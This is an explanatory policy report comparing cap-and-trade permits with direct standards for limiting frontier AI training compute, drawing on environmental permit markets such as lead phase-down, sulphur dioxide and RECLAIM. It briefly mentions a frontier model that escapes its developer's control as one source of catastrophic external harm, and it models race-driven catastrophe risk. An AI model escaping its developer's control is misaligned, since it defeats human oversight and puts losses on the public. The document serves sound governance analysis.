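# Tradable permits or direct standards for regulating large AI training runs

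## What would permits or standards for frontier training regulate?

The most capable general-purpose AI models are produced by training runs, long computations in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well on a very large body of data. Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A company that trains the most capable of these models is a frontier developer. A government that wants to limit such training has two main instruments. It can set a direct standard, which specifies what each developer must do or may not exceed. It can also use cap-and-trade, in which it sets a total for the whole industry and divides that total into permits that developers can buy and sell.

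The rules now in force are direct standards, such as the European Union's requirements for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. No government appears to run a market in training permits, which so far exist only as proposals.

The choice became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said within days of each other that AI development needs to slow down. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei hoped that the leading companies could agree, with the government's help, on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". To write such a limit into law, legislators would have to decide what quantity it applies to and whether developers may trade their shares of it.

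### Harm that falls on others

Economists call a harm external when the party that causes it does not bear all of it. The owner of a coal-fired power station pays for the coal but not for the medical bills of neighbours who breathe the smoke, so he burns more coal than he would if he paid for both. Similarly, if a frontier model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, or escapes its developer's control, most of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision to train it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also count environmental pressure on local communities and the displacement of workers and artists among AI's external harms. Their list includes the systemic risk from rapid frontier development, which is the main target of limits on training runs.

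*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how this risk arises among competing developers. Each of three companies chooses what share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake, but a company that speeds up counts only its own third of the loss. Speeding up also improves its odds of winning the market by arriving first. In Gan's simulation, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

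These numbers describe a scenario that helps show where the gap comes from. They are not evidence of how fast companies really race, because Gan takes the 18 months from another group's worked example and sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces racing. The model also understates the external harm in one respect, because the common rule counts only the companies' own stakes, not everyone else's losses. Restraint by a single company does not help much in the model because its rivals slow down only part of the way, which is one reason to look to a government rather than to voluntary pledges.

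### Standards, permits and taxes

Under a direct standard, a firm cannot transfer its obligation to someone else. A pollution regulator, for example, might limit the weight of sulphur dioxide that every power plant may emit per unit of fuel it burns. In AI, the EU requires providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to evaluate the models and to assess and reduce their systemic risks (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

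A tradable permit gives its holder the right to a set amount of a regulated activity, and the holder may sell it. For example, a government can issue a fixed number of allowances to emit one tonne of sulphur dioxide each, and a plant that can cut emissions cheaply can sell its spare allowances to one that can't. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the clearest example for AI, a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries would cap their total production of computing hardware and robots, auction permits, and let the buyers trade them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes allowances for the operations that companies use to serve models to consumers, and exempts training on the grounds that a blanket cap would harm research. Neither scheme requires permits for training runs themselves.

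Cap-and-trade also differs from a credit programme, in which firms earn saleable credits for beating a baseline. A credit programme does not cap total emissions, so they can still rise as an industry grows. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, because Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

A tax is the third instrument. The government sets a price per unit, and firms choose the quantity. A carbon tax, for example, charges for each tonne of carbon dioxide. An AI counterpart would charge for each computing operation above some allowance, and is one of the excise taxes on specific AI activities that Faivre and Cen consider. They add that a tax can fund the regulator's capacity. Auctioning permits could do the same.

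### What a rule could limit

The narrowest target is the compute used in one training run. In principle, this is simple to calculate by multiplying a chip's speed by its running time and the number of chips. Heim and Koessler's example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Deciding where a run begins and ends is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage on bulk data, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to the compute when they wrote. The preamble to the EU's law also counts fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

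A limit on single runs can also miss a developer's growth. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. If so, a cap at GPT-4.5's level would not have constrained GPT-5, even though OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

A limit on a developer's total training compute across all its runs in a year would close part of the gap left by a per-run threshold, which allows many runs just under the line. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

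R&D compute is a broader category still, because it includes the experiments that precede a final run and models that the developer never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3 and 22.6 percent at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, over roughly the following year. Their share of computing operations is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, a rule that covers only final runs leaves most research spending unregulated, including the work of finding out what to train next.

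A rule can instead leave the amount of computing unrestricted and regulate the safeguards around a run, such as protecting the finished model against theft or running tests during training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how such rules could tighten over time, first requiring notice of a planned run, then a risk assessment, and then a regulator's advance approval, as rocket launches already do.

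In Gan's model, if the race continues, raising every company's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while the common rule on research speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. Much of that difference comes from the model's assumption that five times the safety compute makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, so extra months help more than extra chips. If safety research scales better than that, safeguards would reduce the risk more. Safeguards are also harder to trade than computing operations, which are much alike whoever performs them, because something like a security audit has no natural unit to sell.

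### Why regulators reach for compute

Governments would rather limit a model's danger itself, but nobody can measure that directly, and compute is at best an imperfect proxy for it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make compute practical to regulate. Large-scale training is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in one system and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because a supplier can refuse to deliver them, whereas algorithms and trained models are files that anyone can copy. Computing power is quantifiable, and the chips come from a highly concentrated industry. Belfield compares this industry with the nuclear trade, where each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to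 three.

Heim and Koessler note that a developer can also estimate a run's compute before starting it, whereas the model's capabilities often become clear only afterwards. A third party usually has its own records of compute use too, because cloud companies own virtually all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

Without access to company records, outsiders can only roughly measure a developer's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies on power capacity, leaked memos and reported cloud bills. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, estimates based on power capacity and on spending differ by only about 6 percent. For Anthropic, an OpenAI memo implies roughly three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while reported cloud bills put Anthropic's spending at 42 percent of OpenAI's. A regulator would need the legal authority to demand the figures.

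### Who trains at the frontier, and how large the runs are

The group of frontier developers is very small when measured by computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers, all American-owned, and converts their hardware into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | 90% interval |
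|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These totals include the computing used to serve customers as well as for research and training. Together, the five probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. A cap on all AI chips would therefore also affect cloud customers and the systems that recommend videos and advertisements.

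A looser definition gives a much larger group. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, uses a sample of 164 "frontier" models released in 2025, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has 33 models from about a dozen developers. The count by computing power is the relevant one for a limit on the very largest runs. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent around $200 million or less on research computing in a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion.

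The size of the biggest runs is less certain, because developers often publish too little to calculate it. The largest run Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, from Musk's company, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models have very likely passed it. Vladimir Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest 2026 models at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and expects 2 × 10^28 by 2028. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, derives the 2026 figure from about 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40 percent of their top speed.

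OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra provides a rough check. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). Each chip of that generation is worth about 2.5 H100s, so three months at the same 40 percent would come to roughly 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The three-month length is a guess, and the result could easily be off by a factor of two. A cluster of 100,000 such chips requires three to five billion dollars of capital, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), which largely explains why so few companies are in the table.

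### What a developer gives up

Economists use the term "abatement" for reducing a regulated activity, and "abatement cost" for what the firm loses by doing so. A power plant abates by fitting filters or burning cleaner coal. An AI developer abates by making a training run smaller, starting it later or cancelling it. The developer then loses the revenue the better model would have earned and the research that would have built on that model.

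*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's sales at an annual rate of more than $40 billion in August 2026 and cites a report of $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. At that rate, Anthropic takes in more in a month than a 100,000-chip cluster costs to build. A developer that delays a run can keep selling its existing models. It loses the extra sales a stronger model would have brought, less whatever the idle chips earn in their next best use. The chips can serve customers or run experiments, or the developer can rent them out, as SpaceX already does with some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The developer must still pay most of the bill for its chips. Anthropic expects to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of that, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap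 Of Faith* (2026).

Abatement cost also depends on what rivals do, more than it does for a power plant. A developer that delays alone may lose its place in the market, but if all developers delay together, each keeps its place and loses only the value of having the same income sooner. In Gan's calibration, almost all of the private reward for speed comes from the contest between developers, so a rule that binds everyone would cost each company far less than the same restraint adopted alone. The argument weakens to the extent that competitors outside the rule's reach, such as those in China, can take the lead.

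The same limit on R&D compute would also burden some developers more than others. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers, while Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training. Capping R&D at a fixed fraction of each company's total compute would have restricted Anthropic more.

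## Why can tradable permits cost less than a uniform standard?

If a uniform limit costs some firms far more than others, the same total reduction costs less when firms that can cut more cheaply do more of the cutting. A regulator could set a separate limit for each firm, but it would need to know every firm's costs, which firms have good reason to exaggerate to get a lenient limit. In a permit market, the regulator doesn't need to know those costs, because each firm compares the price of a permit with its own cost of cutting and buys or sells accordingly.

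Total cost is lowest when every firm has the same marginal abatement cost. Suppose one factory spends $24 on its last tonne of reduction and another spends $8. Shifting reductions from the first factory to the second saves money until their marginal costs are equal.

### Two firms and a cap

Suppose firms A and B each emit 10 tonnes of a pollutant, and the government wants to cut the total from 20 tonnes to 12. Cutting *a* tonnes costs firm A *a*² dollars and firm B 3*a*² dollars. Their marginal costs, the slopes of their cost curves, are 2*a* and 6*a*.

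A uniform standard makes each firm cut 4 tonnes. A spends $16 and B spends $48, for a total of $64. At that point A's marginal cost is $8 and B's is $24.

Now suppose the government gives each firm six one-tonne permits and lets them trade. A's fifth tonne would cost $9 to cut, while B's fourth tonne costs $21. If A cuts one more tonne and sells B the spare permit for $15, each firm gains $6. A second sale also pays, because A's sixth tonne costs $11 and B's third costs $15. A third sale doesn't, because A would spend $13 to save B only $9. Trading therefore stops with A cutting 6 tonnes and B cutting 2, where both have a marginal cost of $12. In a competitive market, every permit sells for that price.

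The total cost is now $36 plus $12, or $48, a quarter less than under the standard. A earns $24 by selling two permits, so its net cost is $12 instead of $16. B pays $36 in all instead of $48. The government only had to set the 12-tonne cap, measure emissions and check them against permits.

Trading saves nothing if the firms have the same costs. If cutting *a* tonnes costs each of them *a*², equal cuts of 4 cost $32 in total, both marginal costs are $8, and neither firm has a reason to trade. Moving one tonne of cutting from one firm to the other would raise the total to $34. Trading also saves very little when costs differ only slightly. It would save 4 percent if B's costs were one and a half times A's, compared with 25 percent if they were three times as high and 67 percent if they were ten times as high.

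A tax of $12 a tonne would lead to the same cuts, since each firm would keep cutting until the next tonne cost more to cut than the tax. But the government would have to know the firms' costs to pick $12, or else find the right rate by trial and error.

### From Dales to Montgomery

The idea of a market in pollution rights comes largely from *Pollution, Property and Prices* (Dales, 1968), by John Dales, a University of Toronto economist who studied pollution in the Great Lakes. According to *Efficiency without Optimality* (Berta, 2020), most economists who wrote about pollution at the time favoured a tax equal to the damage done by the last unit emitted, while governments preferred direct limits. Dales thought this tax was impossible to calculate because nobody could reliably price damage to health, recreation or the look of a lake. He proposed instead that politicians set the total amount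 of pollution and let trading determine who emits it.

A permit market can reach a chosen total cheaply, but it doesn't help the regulator judge whether that total is sensible. Its attraction for Dales was that nobody has to put a price on the harm. The regulator needs only a quantity it can count.

Dales gave no formal proof that his market would minimise cost. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, supplied one. The reasoning is easiest to follow when only the total quantity of emissions matters. Let *e* be a firm's emissions, *c*(*e*) the cost of holding them down to that level, *l* the number of permits the firm receives free and *p* the market price. The firm's whole bill is

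*c*(*e*) + *p*(*e* − *l*).

The second term is what the firm pays for extra permits or earns from spare ones. The firm minimizes its bill by cutting emissions until its marginal abatement cost equals *p*. All firms face the same price and do the same, so their marginal costs are equal, which is the condition for the lowest total cost. The price settles where the firms' combined demand for permits matches the cap. It also equals the amount by which total cost would fall if the government issued one more permit, which economists call the shadow price of the cap.

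William Baumol and Wallace Oates had published a similar proof for a tax in 1971. Berta points out that Dales and Montgomery both treated the difficulty of adjusting a tax as a drawback of taxes, but assumed that a permit market would find its price at no cost. Much of the later work on permit markets concerns that assumption.

### Who receives the permits

The number of free permits, *l*, changes the firm's bill by the same amount however much it emits, so it doesn't affect how much the firm cuts. A firm that got its permits free still gives up $12 for each one it uses instead of selling. However the permits are first divided between the two firms above, A ends up emitting 4 tonnes and B 8.

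| How the permits start out | A's net cost | B's net cost | Government revenue | Cost of cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six free to each firm | $12 | $36 | $0 | $48 |
| All twelve free to A | −$60 | $108 | $0 | $48 |
| All twelve free to B | $84 | −$36 | $0 | $48 |
| Auction | $84 | $108 | $144 | $48 |
| Uniform standard, no trading | $16 | $48 | $0 | $64 |

Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property and think it is a main reason democracies have adopted cap-and-trade. A legislature can use free permits to win support without loosening the cap or raising the total cost. In 1990, when Congress was debating sulphur dioxide permits, bonus permits for Ohio's coal-burning power companies secured the vote of Senator John Glenn.

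If the government auctions the permits, firms pay for permits as well as for cuts. In the example, the firms pay $192 in total, three times their bill under the uniform standard, even though the cuts cost only $48. The other $144 goes to the government, which can spend it or use it to lower other taxes. This helps explain why industries usually press for free permits and why firms may prefer a standard to an auction, even when the cuts cost more under the standard.

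Free allocation can change a firm's behaviour if its future share of permits depends on what it does now. Hahn and Stavins explain that giving out permits according to last year's output in effect subsidises production. Firms produce more to earn more permits, and the permit price has to rise to keep the total under the cap. Giving out next year's training permits in proportion to this year's training compute would similarly reward developers for using more compute now. The initial allocation also matters to a firm that cannot borrow easily, because it can sell permits from a large grant to raise cash for investment.

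### The conditions behind the result

Tradable permits save money only if firms' marginal costs differ, since otherwise there is nothing to gain from trade. The market also needs many traders who take the price as given. A and B do this in the example, but two real firms would try to influence the price. A large seller can hold permits back to push the price up, and a large buyer can buy fewer to keep it down, so some worthwhile trades never happen.

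Trading must also be cheap for permits to save money. *Transaction Costs and Tradeable Permits* (Stavins, 1995) examines the effects of transaction costs, and *Transaction Costs and Markets for Pollution Control* summarises the work for the magazine *Resources*. These costs come from finding a partner, bargaining, and monitoring and enforcing trades, though the government usually pays for enforcement. They use up resources directly and prevent exchanges that would have benefited both sides.

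Suppose that A and B must pay a broker $8 for each permit they trade. They now trade one permit instead of two, because the second trade would save them only $4. A cuts 5 tonnes and B cuts 3, which costs $52, and the fee brings the total to $60. That is $12 more than trading without a fee would cost, because they pay the $8 fee and lose the $4 saving from the second trade. A fee of $16, the gap between the two marginal costs under equal cuts, would end trading and bring the cost back to $64.

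If nobody trades, a permit market costs about the same as a uniform standard, plus whatever the government spends on running the market. The Fox River in Wisconsin came close to this, because administrative requirements eliminated nearly all the potential gains from trading water-pollution permits. Hahn and Stavins report a much smaller loss in the American market for lead in petrol, where transaction costs reduced the programme's cost-effectiveness by 10 to 20 percent.

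Transaction costs can also break the independence property. If the fee is the same for every permit, the first allocation does not affect the final cuts as long as the same firm remains the seller. If A receives all twelve permits, it still ends up cutting 5 tonnes. But if B receives them all, B becomes the seller and A has to pay the fee on top of the price, so A cuts 7 tonnes and B only 1. Discounts on large trades also make the first allocation matter. Stavins concludes that a legislature may have less freedom to hand out permits as it likes than the theorem suggests, and that this strengthens the case for an auction.

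He was least confident about permits in thin markets, because with fewer traders, partners are harder to find and there are fewer recent prices to bargain from. A handful of frontier developers could easily find one another, but they would have few past trades to guide them on price, and lawyers would probably negotiate each sale.

The regulator must also be able to measure the quantity it has capped. A firm that can understate its emissions can sell permits it still needs, so total emissions rise above the cap even though reported emissions stay within it. If the regulator can't observe the harm and caps a proxy instead, the cap limits the proxy but not necessarily the harm.

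Penalties have to be credible because a firm buys a permit only if going without one would cost it more. The expected cost of going without is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If that comes to $8 a tonne in the example, nobody will pay more than $8 for a permit. A then cuts 4 tonnes and B cuts one and a third, which leaves total emissions at 14.7 tonnes instead of 12.

Finally, a unit has to do the same harm wherever a firm uses it. Suppose B is upwind of a town and each of its tonnes does twice as much harm as one of A's. If each firm uses six permits, the total harm is 6 + 12 = 18. After A sells two permits to B, it is 4 + 16 = 20, even though total emissions have not changed. The same problem would arise if the same amount of computing were more dangerous in one training run than in another.

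Montgomery's theorem dealt with this difficulty, which is why it is narrower than many summaries suggest. *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* (Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg, 1983) explains that he analysed two kinds of licence. The first gives the right to add to the concentration of pollution at a particular place. He proved that a market in these licences reaches the lowest cost from any initial allocation, but a factory whose smoke drifts over many places would have to buy licences in many separate markets. The second is a licence to emit, which firms could trade only if pollution did not increase at any place. This market reached the lowest cost only from certain initial allocations, and sometimes no suitable allocation existed. Krupnick and colleagues showed that this problem disappears if firms may make any trade that keeps every place within its air-quality standard, even if pollution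 rises in some places.

The proof assumes that each firm's cost depends only on its own emissions, but a frontier developer's cost also depends on what its rivals do. A developer that sells a training permit helps a rival build a stronger model, so it will ask for more than its own lost research is worth. A buyer may also pay extra to keep the permit from a competitor. The price would then partly reflect the rivalry, and permits might not go to the developers that could use them most productively.

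Trading also saves money only if firms care about cost. Hahn and Stavins mention managers who keep permits because selling them is a nuisance, and owners who overvalue what they already hold. A developer that distrusts its rivals' safety practices might refuse to sell them permits at any price.

### Estimating the saving in advance

A government can get a rough idea of the possible saving before it designs a market. Newell and Stavins (1999), in *Cost Heterogeneity and the Potential Savings from Market-Based Policies*, derived formulas that need only a few averages. The first input, α, measures how much firms differ in emissions per unit of output before regulation. The second, β, measures how much they differ in their response to a permit price, meaning how far each firm cuts for every extra dollar. Each is a variance divided by the square of the mean, so a value of zero means that all firms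 are alike. Compared with a standard that requires the same percentage cut from everyone, the proportion saved by trading is approximately

1 − 1/(1 + α + β).

In the two-firm example, α is zero because the firms start out the same. Firm A cuts half a tonne for each dollar of price and firm B cuts a sixth of a tonne, which makes β 0.25. The formula gives a saving of 20 percent, but the true saving is 25 percent. The formula underestimates the saving because it is an approximation around the average firm, and it becomes less accurate when firms differ in lopsided ways or the target is very strict.

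A uniform emission rate, meaning the same emissions allowed per unit of output, needs a slightly different formula that also depends on *R*, the fraction of total emissions to be cut:

1 − *R*²/(*R*²(1 + β) + α).

Newell and Stavins applied it to American power plants under the sulphur dioxide programme. Using only the differences in the plants' initial emission rates, with α at 0.23 and a cut of 61 percent, they estimated that trading would save 38 percent. Differences in how the plants responded to price would increase the saving. Carlson and colleagues, in a study that needed much more data, estimated the potential saving at about 43 percent.

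One study estimated that cutting nitrogen oxides from power plants in the eastern United States would cost $1.99 billion under a uniform rate and $0.98 billion under a market, a saving of 51 percent. The saving was 44 percent compared with equal percentage cuts. An earlier survey cited in the study covered ten studies of air pollution and found that direct regulation cost between 1.1 and 22 times as much as the cheapest way of reaching the same target. Because that range is so wide, the general case for permits is little guide to the savings in any particular industry.

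All of these figures are potential savings. The formulas leave out transaction costs, market power and the cost of running the scheme, and they assume a cruder standard than most regulators write, since real rules often have exemptions for firms with high costs. They also leave out a benefit of trading: a firm can earn money by finding cheaper ways to cut even after it has met its target.

Firm size does not appear in either formula because both standards already scale with it. The fact that OpenAI has far more computing than SpaceXAI is therefore not, on its own, a reason to prefer trading to an equal percentage cut. Size does matter under a fixed ceiling on training compute, which allows every developer the same absolute amount. Newell and Stavins left that type of rule out of their comparison because they knew of no environmental policy that used one and thought it unreasonable where firms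 differ greatly in size.

Estimating β for AI would require knowing how much training each developer would give up at various permit prices, and no such figures appear to exist. With so few firms, the estimate could also depend heavily on one of them. If four developers had the costs of firm A and a fifth had those of firm B, trading would save about 18 percent compared with equal cuts, and all of that saving would come from purchases by the fifth developer, the only buyer.

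## When have permit markets worked in environmental regulation?

A permit programme can succeed by cutting emissions and by doing so at a lower cost than a direct standard would have imposed. The cap explains the fall in emissions, since a standard that allowed the same total would cut them by as much, so only the cost saving can be credited to trading.

Researchers usually test whether a permit programme reduced emissions by comparing the plants it covers with similar plants outside it. Cost is harder to study because they must estimate what the same plants would have spent under a standard that nobody imposed. Meng and Thivierge (2022), in *Do environmental markets improve allocative efficiency?*, point out that governments like permit markets because a regulator needn't know each polluter's costs, yet most evaluations require researchers to estimate those costs. Many evaluations also assume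 that trading saved money and estimate only how much.

Trading varied widely across the five programmes below. Refineries in one market traded rights to half of the lead they used, while another market had a single trade in six years.

### Lead in American petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, a fuel's resistance to igniting too early. Cars from the 1975 model year onwards needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins their catalytic converters. Evidence was also growing that lead from exhausts lowered children's IQ and raised adults' blood pressure. From October 1979, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a lead limit for each refinery. In November 1982 it changed the limit to 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol and let a refinery that used less lead sell its unused rights to one that used more. It lowered the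 limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986. Refineries could save unused rights from 1985 and use them until the end of 1987, when trading ended.

About 250 refineries took part in lead trading. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that traded rights rose from around 7 percent of all lead used in the third quarter of 1983 to more than half in the second quarter of 1987. Trading was easy because the EPA left the terms to the refiners. Every quarter, each refinery reported its lead use, petrol output and trading partners, and the agency checked the lead figures against the additive manufacturers' sales records.

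Lead use would have fallen even without the rules on refineries, as drivers scrapped their old cars. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the rules accounted for about 36 percent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Some of that 36 percent came before trading began, when each refinery had to meet its limit on its own.

The evidence on cost is rougher, because the EPA never collected comprehensive data on permit prices. Robert Hahn and Gordon Hester used anecdotal reports of prices below one cent a gram at first, and two to five cents once refineries could save rights, and concluded that the programme saved hundreds of millions of dollars. The EPA had predicted that saving rights would by itself cut the cost of the 0.1-gram limit by 16 to 20 percent, or up to $226 million, if refineries saved 9.1 billion grams. They saved 10.6 billion, so the EPA probably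 underestimated the reduction in cost.

Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, looked for savings in the refineries' investments instead. They followed 378 refineries, almost the whole industry, from 1971 to 1995 and recorded when 63 of them installed isomerisation equipment, which raises octane without lead. They then estimated how a refinery's chance of installing it in a given year depended on its size, its existing equipment, the strictness of the lead rules and whether it had to meet them without trading.

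Making the rules 10 percent stricter raised the rate of installation by about 40 percent. Under flexible rules, refineries with low costs were much more likely to invest than refineries with high costs, and this gap was wider than when each refinery had to comply alone. Small, simple refineries in particular mostly did not invest, as one would expect if buying rights cost them less than the equipment. Kerr and Newell found the same pattern when they used the 1983 trades of 114 refineries to predict which would be sellers.

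This is good evidence that trading steered investment to where it was cheapest, but it does not show how much money trading saved. The estimates depend on only 63 installations. Kerr and Newell also counted 1971 to 1978 as flexible years, although refineries had no binding limit on lead then, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of trading. Newell and Rogers note that a uniform standard might have led to more installations in total, because it would have forced high-cost refineries to invest as well.

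The market also had a serious design flaw. The EPA limited lead per gallon rather than total lead, which made the scheme closer to a credit programme than to cap-and-trade. Large service stations found that they could gain rights to sell by mixing alcohol into leaded petrol, which added volume and so lowered the average lead content. By the beginning of 1985, 300 of these "alcohol blenders" were reporting trades, and a year later there were twice as many. Their reports contained so many errors that EPA staff had to process them by hand, and in the meantime some blenders may have sold rights that did not exist and gone out of business before anyone noticed. The loophole did have some benefit, because blending was a cheap way of reducing lead.

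### Sulphur dioxide from American power stations

In 1990, Congress set up a much larger market to reduce acid rain. It aimed to limit power stations to 8.95 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year, about half of their 1980 emissions. The first phase began in 1995 and covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, at 110 plants run by 61 utilities, according to the magazine Choices. The second began in 2000 and covered every fossil-fuelled unit above 25 megawatts, including about 1,100 that burned coal. Utilities received free allowances in proportion to the fuel they had burned in 1985–87 and could trade them or save them for later years. A utility without enough allowances had to pay $2,000 for each excess ton.

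Monitors measured each unit's emissions continuously. In 1995 these more accurate readings were about 7 percent higher than estimates based on fuel records, which made the cap that much tighter than Congress's planners had assumed.

By 1997, a sulphur dioxide allowance cost about $100. Industry had predicted $1,500, and the head of the EPA cited the difference as a success for the programme. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000) disagreed in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*. They found that for plants using low-sulphur coal, lower coal prices and better technology had more than halved the cost of cutting emissions since 1985. These changes would also have made a direct standard cheaper, as long as it let each plant choose its own method.

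To isolate the effect of trading, Carlson and colleagues estimated each unit's cost of switching to cleaner coal. They then calculated the cost of reaching the actual emission levels of 1995 and 1996 in three cases: if every unit had met the same emission rate, if the units that could cut emissions most cheaply had made most of the cuts, and with the cuts divided as the utilities actually divided them.

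| Annual cost, millions of 1995 dollars | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform emission-rate standard | 802 | 777 |
| Cheapest division of the cuts | 552 | 571 |
| Possible saving from trading | 250 | 206 |
| Estimated actual cost | 832 | 910 |

The utilities therefore spent slightly more than they would have under a uniform standard, despite the possible savings from trading. Few of them traded in those years. Some state regulators, who decide which costs a utility may pass on to customers, approved in advance spending on scrubbers (equipment that removes sulphur from smoke) to protect local miners of high-sulphur coal. They left it unclear whether utilities could recover the cost of other methods. Congress also gave 3.5 million bonus allowances to utilities that installed scrubbers. In many states, utilities could not recover the cost of an allowance until they used it.

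The allowance price did not reveal this, because only the utilities that traded set the price, and many did not trade at all. At about $90, it was close to the marginal cost in the least-cost solution ($101 in 1995 and $71 in 1996), as it would be in an efficient market.

The finding that trading cost more than a uniform standard is less secure than the finding that it saved less than it could have. The model leaves out the cost of breaking old coal contracts, which a utility might sensibly have avoided for a few years. An industry survey by Denny Ellerman and colleagues put the actual cost in 1995 at $728 million, which is less than the cost of the uniform standard in the table but $176 million more than the cheapest solution.

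Carlson and colleagues forecast costs for 2010, when they expected the market to be mature. They put the cost at $1.04 billion with efficient trading, $1.82 billion under a uniform rate, and $2.6 billion if plants were forced to install scrubbers. About half of trading's savings over compulsory scrubbers would thus come from letting plants choose their method, which a well-designed standard also does. Claims about the savings from permits often rest on a comparison with the least flexible kind of standard.

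Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, estimated the savings from trading in 2002, the third year of the second phase. They modelled how 761 coal-fired units chose between types of coal and scrubbers, then predicted their choices under a uniform rate that gave the same total emissions. Trading saved about $200 million that year, much less than forecast, partly because the units were still using allowances from elsewhere and emitted 40 percent more than their own allocation. The equivalent uniform standard was therefore fairly lax, and trading saves less when there is less to cut. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of saving allowances to postpone cuts, so they treat it as a lower bound.

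They then estimated how many people breathed the fine particles that sulphur dioxide forms. Compared with the uniform rate, trading reduced health damage by $170 million, or 0.18 percent. But compared with each unit emitting only what its own allowances, including saved ones, permitted, trading increased health damage by $2.1 billion, or 1.8 percent. Plants in sparsely populated areas west of the Mississippi had sold allowances to plants in the Midwest and East, where more people live downwind.

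The $200 million cost saving and the $2.1 billion health figure are measured against different baselines, so the difference between them does not show that trading was a mistake. The cost saving covers 761 units and is measured against a uniform rate, while the health figure covers every unit in the programme and is measured against no trading. Nobody has calculated the cost saving for that wider comparison, and it could be much larger than $200 million. The two results do show that trades can lower total cost and move the harm to where it is worse.

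The programme's effect on emissions is harder to measure because it covered nearly every large power station in the country, leaving researchers no comparable plants outside it. Carlson and colleagues assumed that without the law, plants would have kept their 1993 emission rates, which were already much lower than those of 1989 because clean coal had become cheaper.

### RECLAIM in Southern California

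The Los Angeles region replaced more than 40 rules with a market in 1994, after industry had fiercely opposed strict new standards. The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, covered 392 facilities, including refineries, power stations and many kinds of factories, that emitted sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. A credit allowed its holder to emit one pound within a particular twelve-month period and could not be saved for later. The regulator planned to reduce the annual supply by more than 70 percent over ten years. To limit local pollution, it let facilities near the coast, where the air was usually worse, buy credits only from other coastal facilities.

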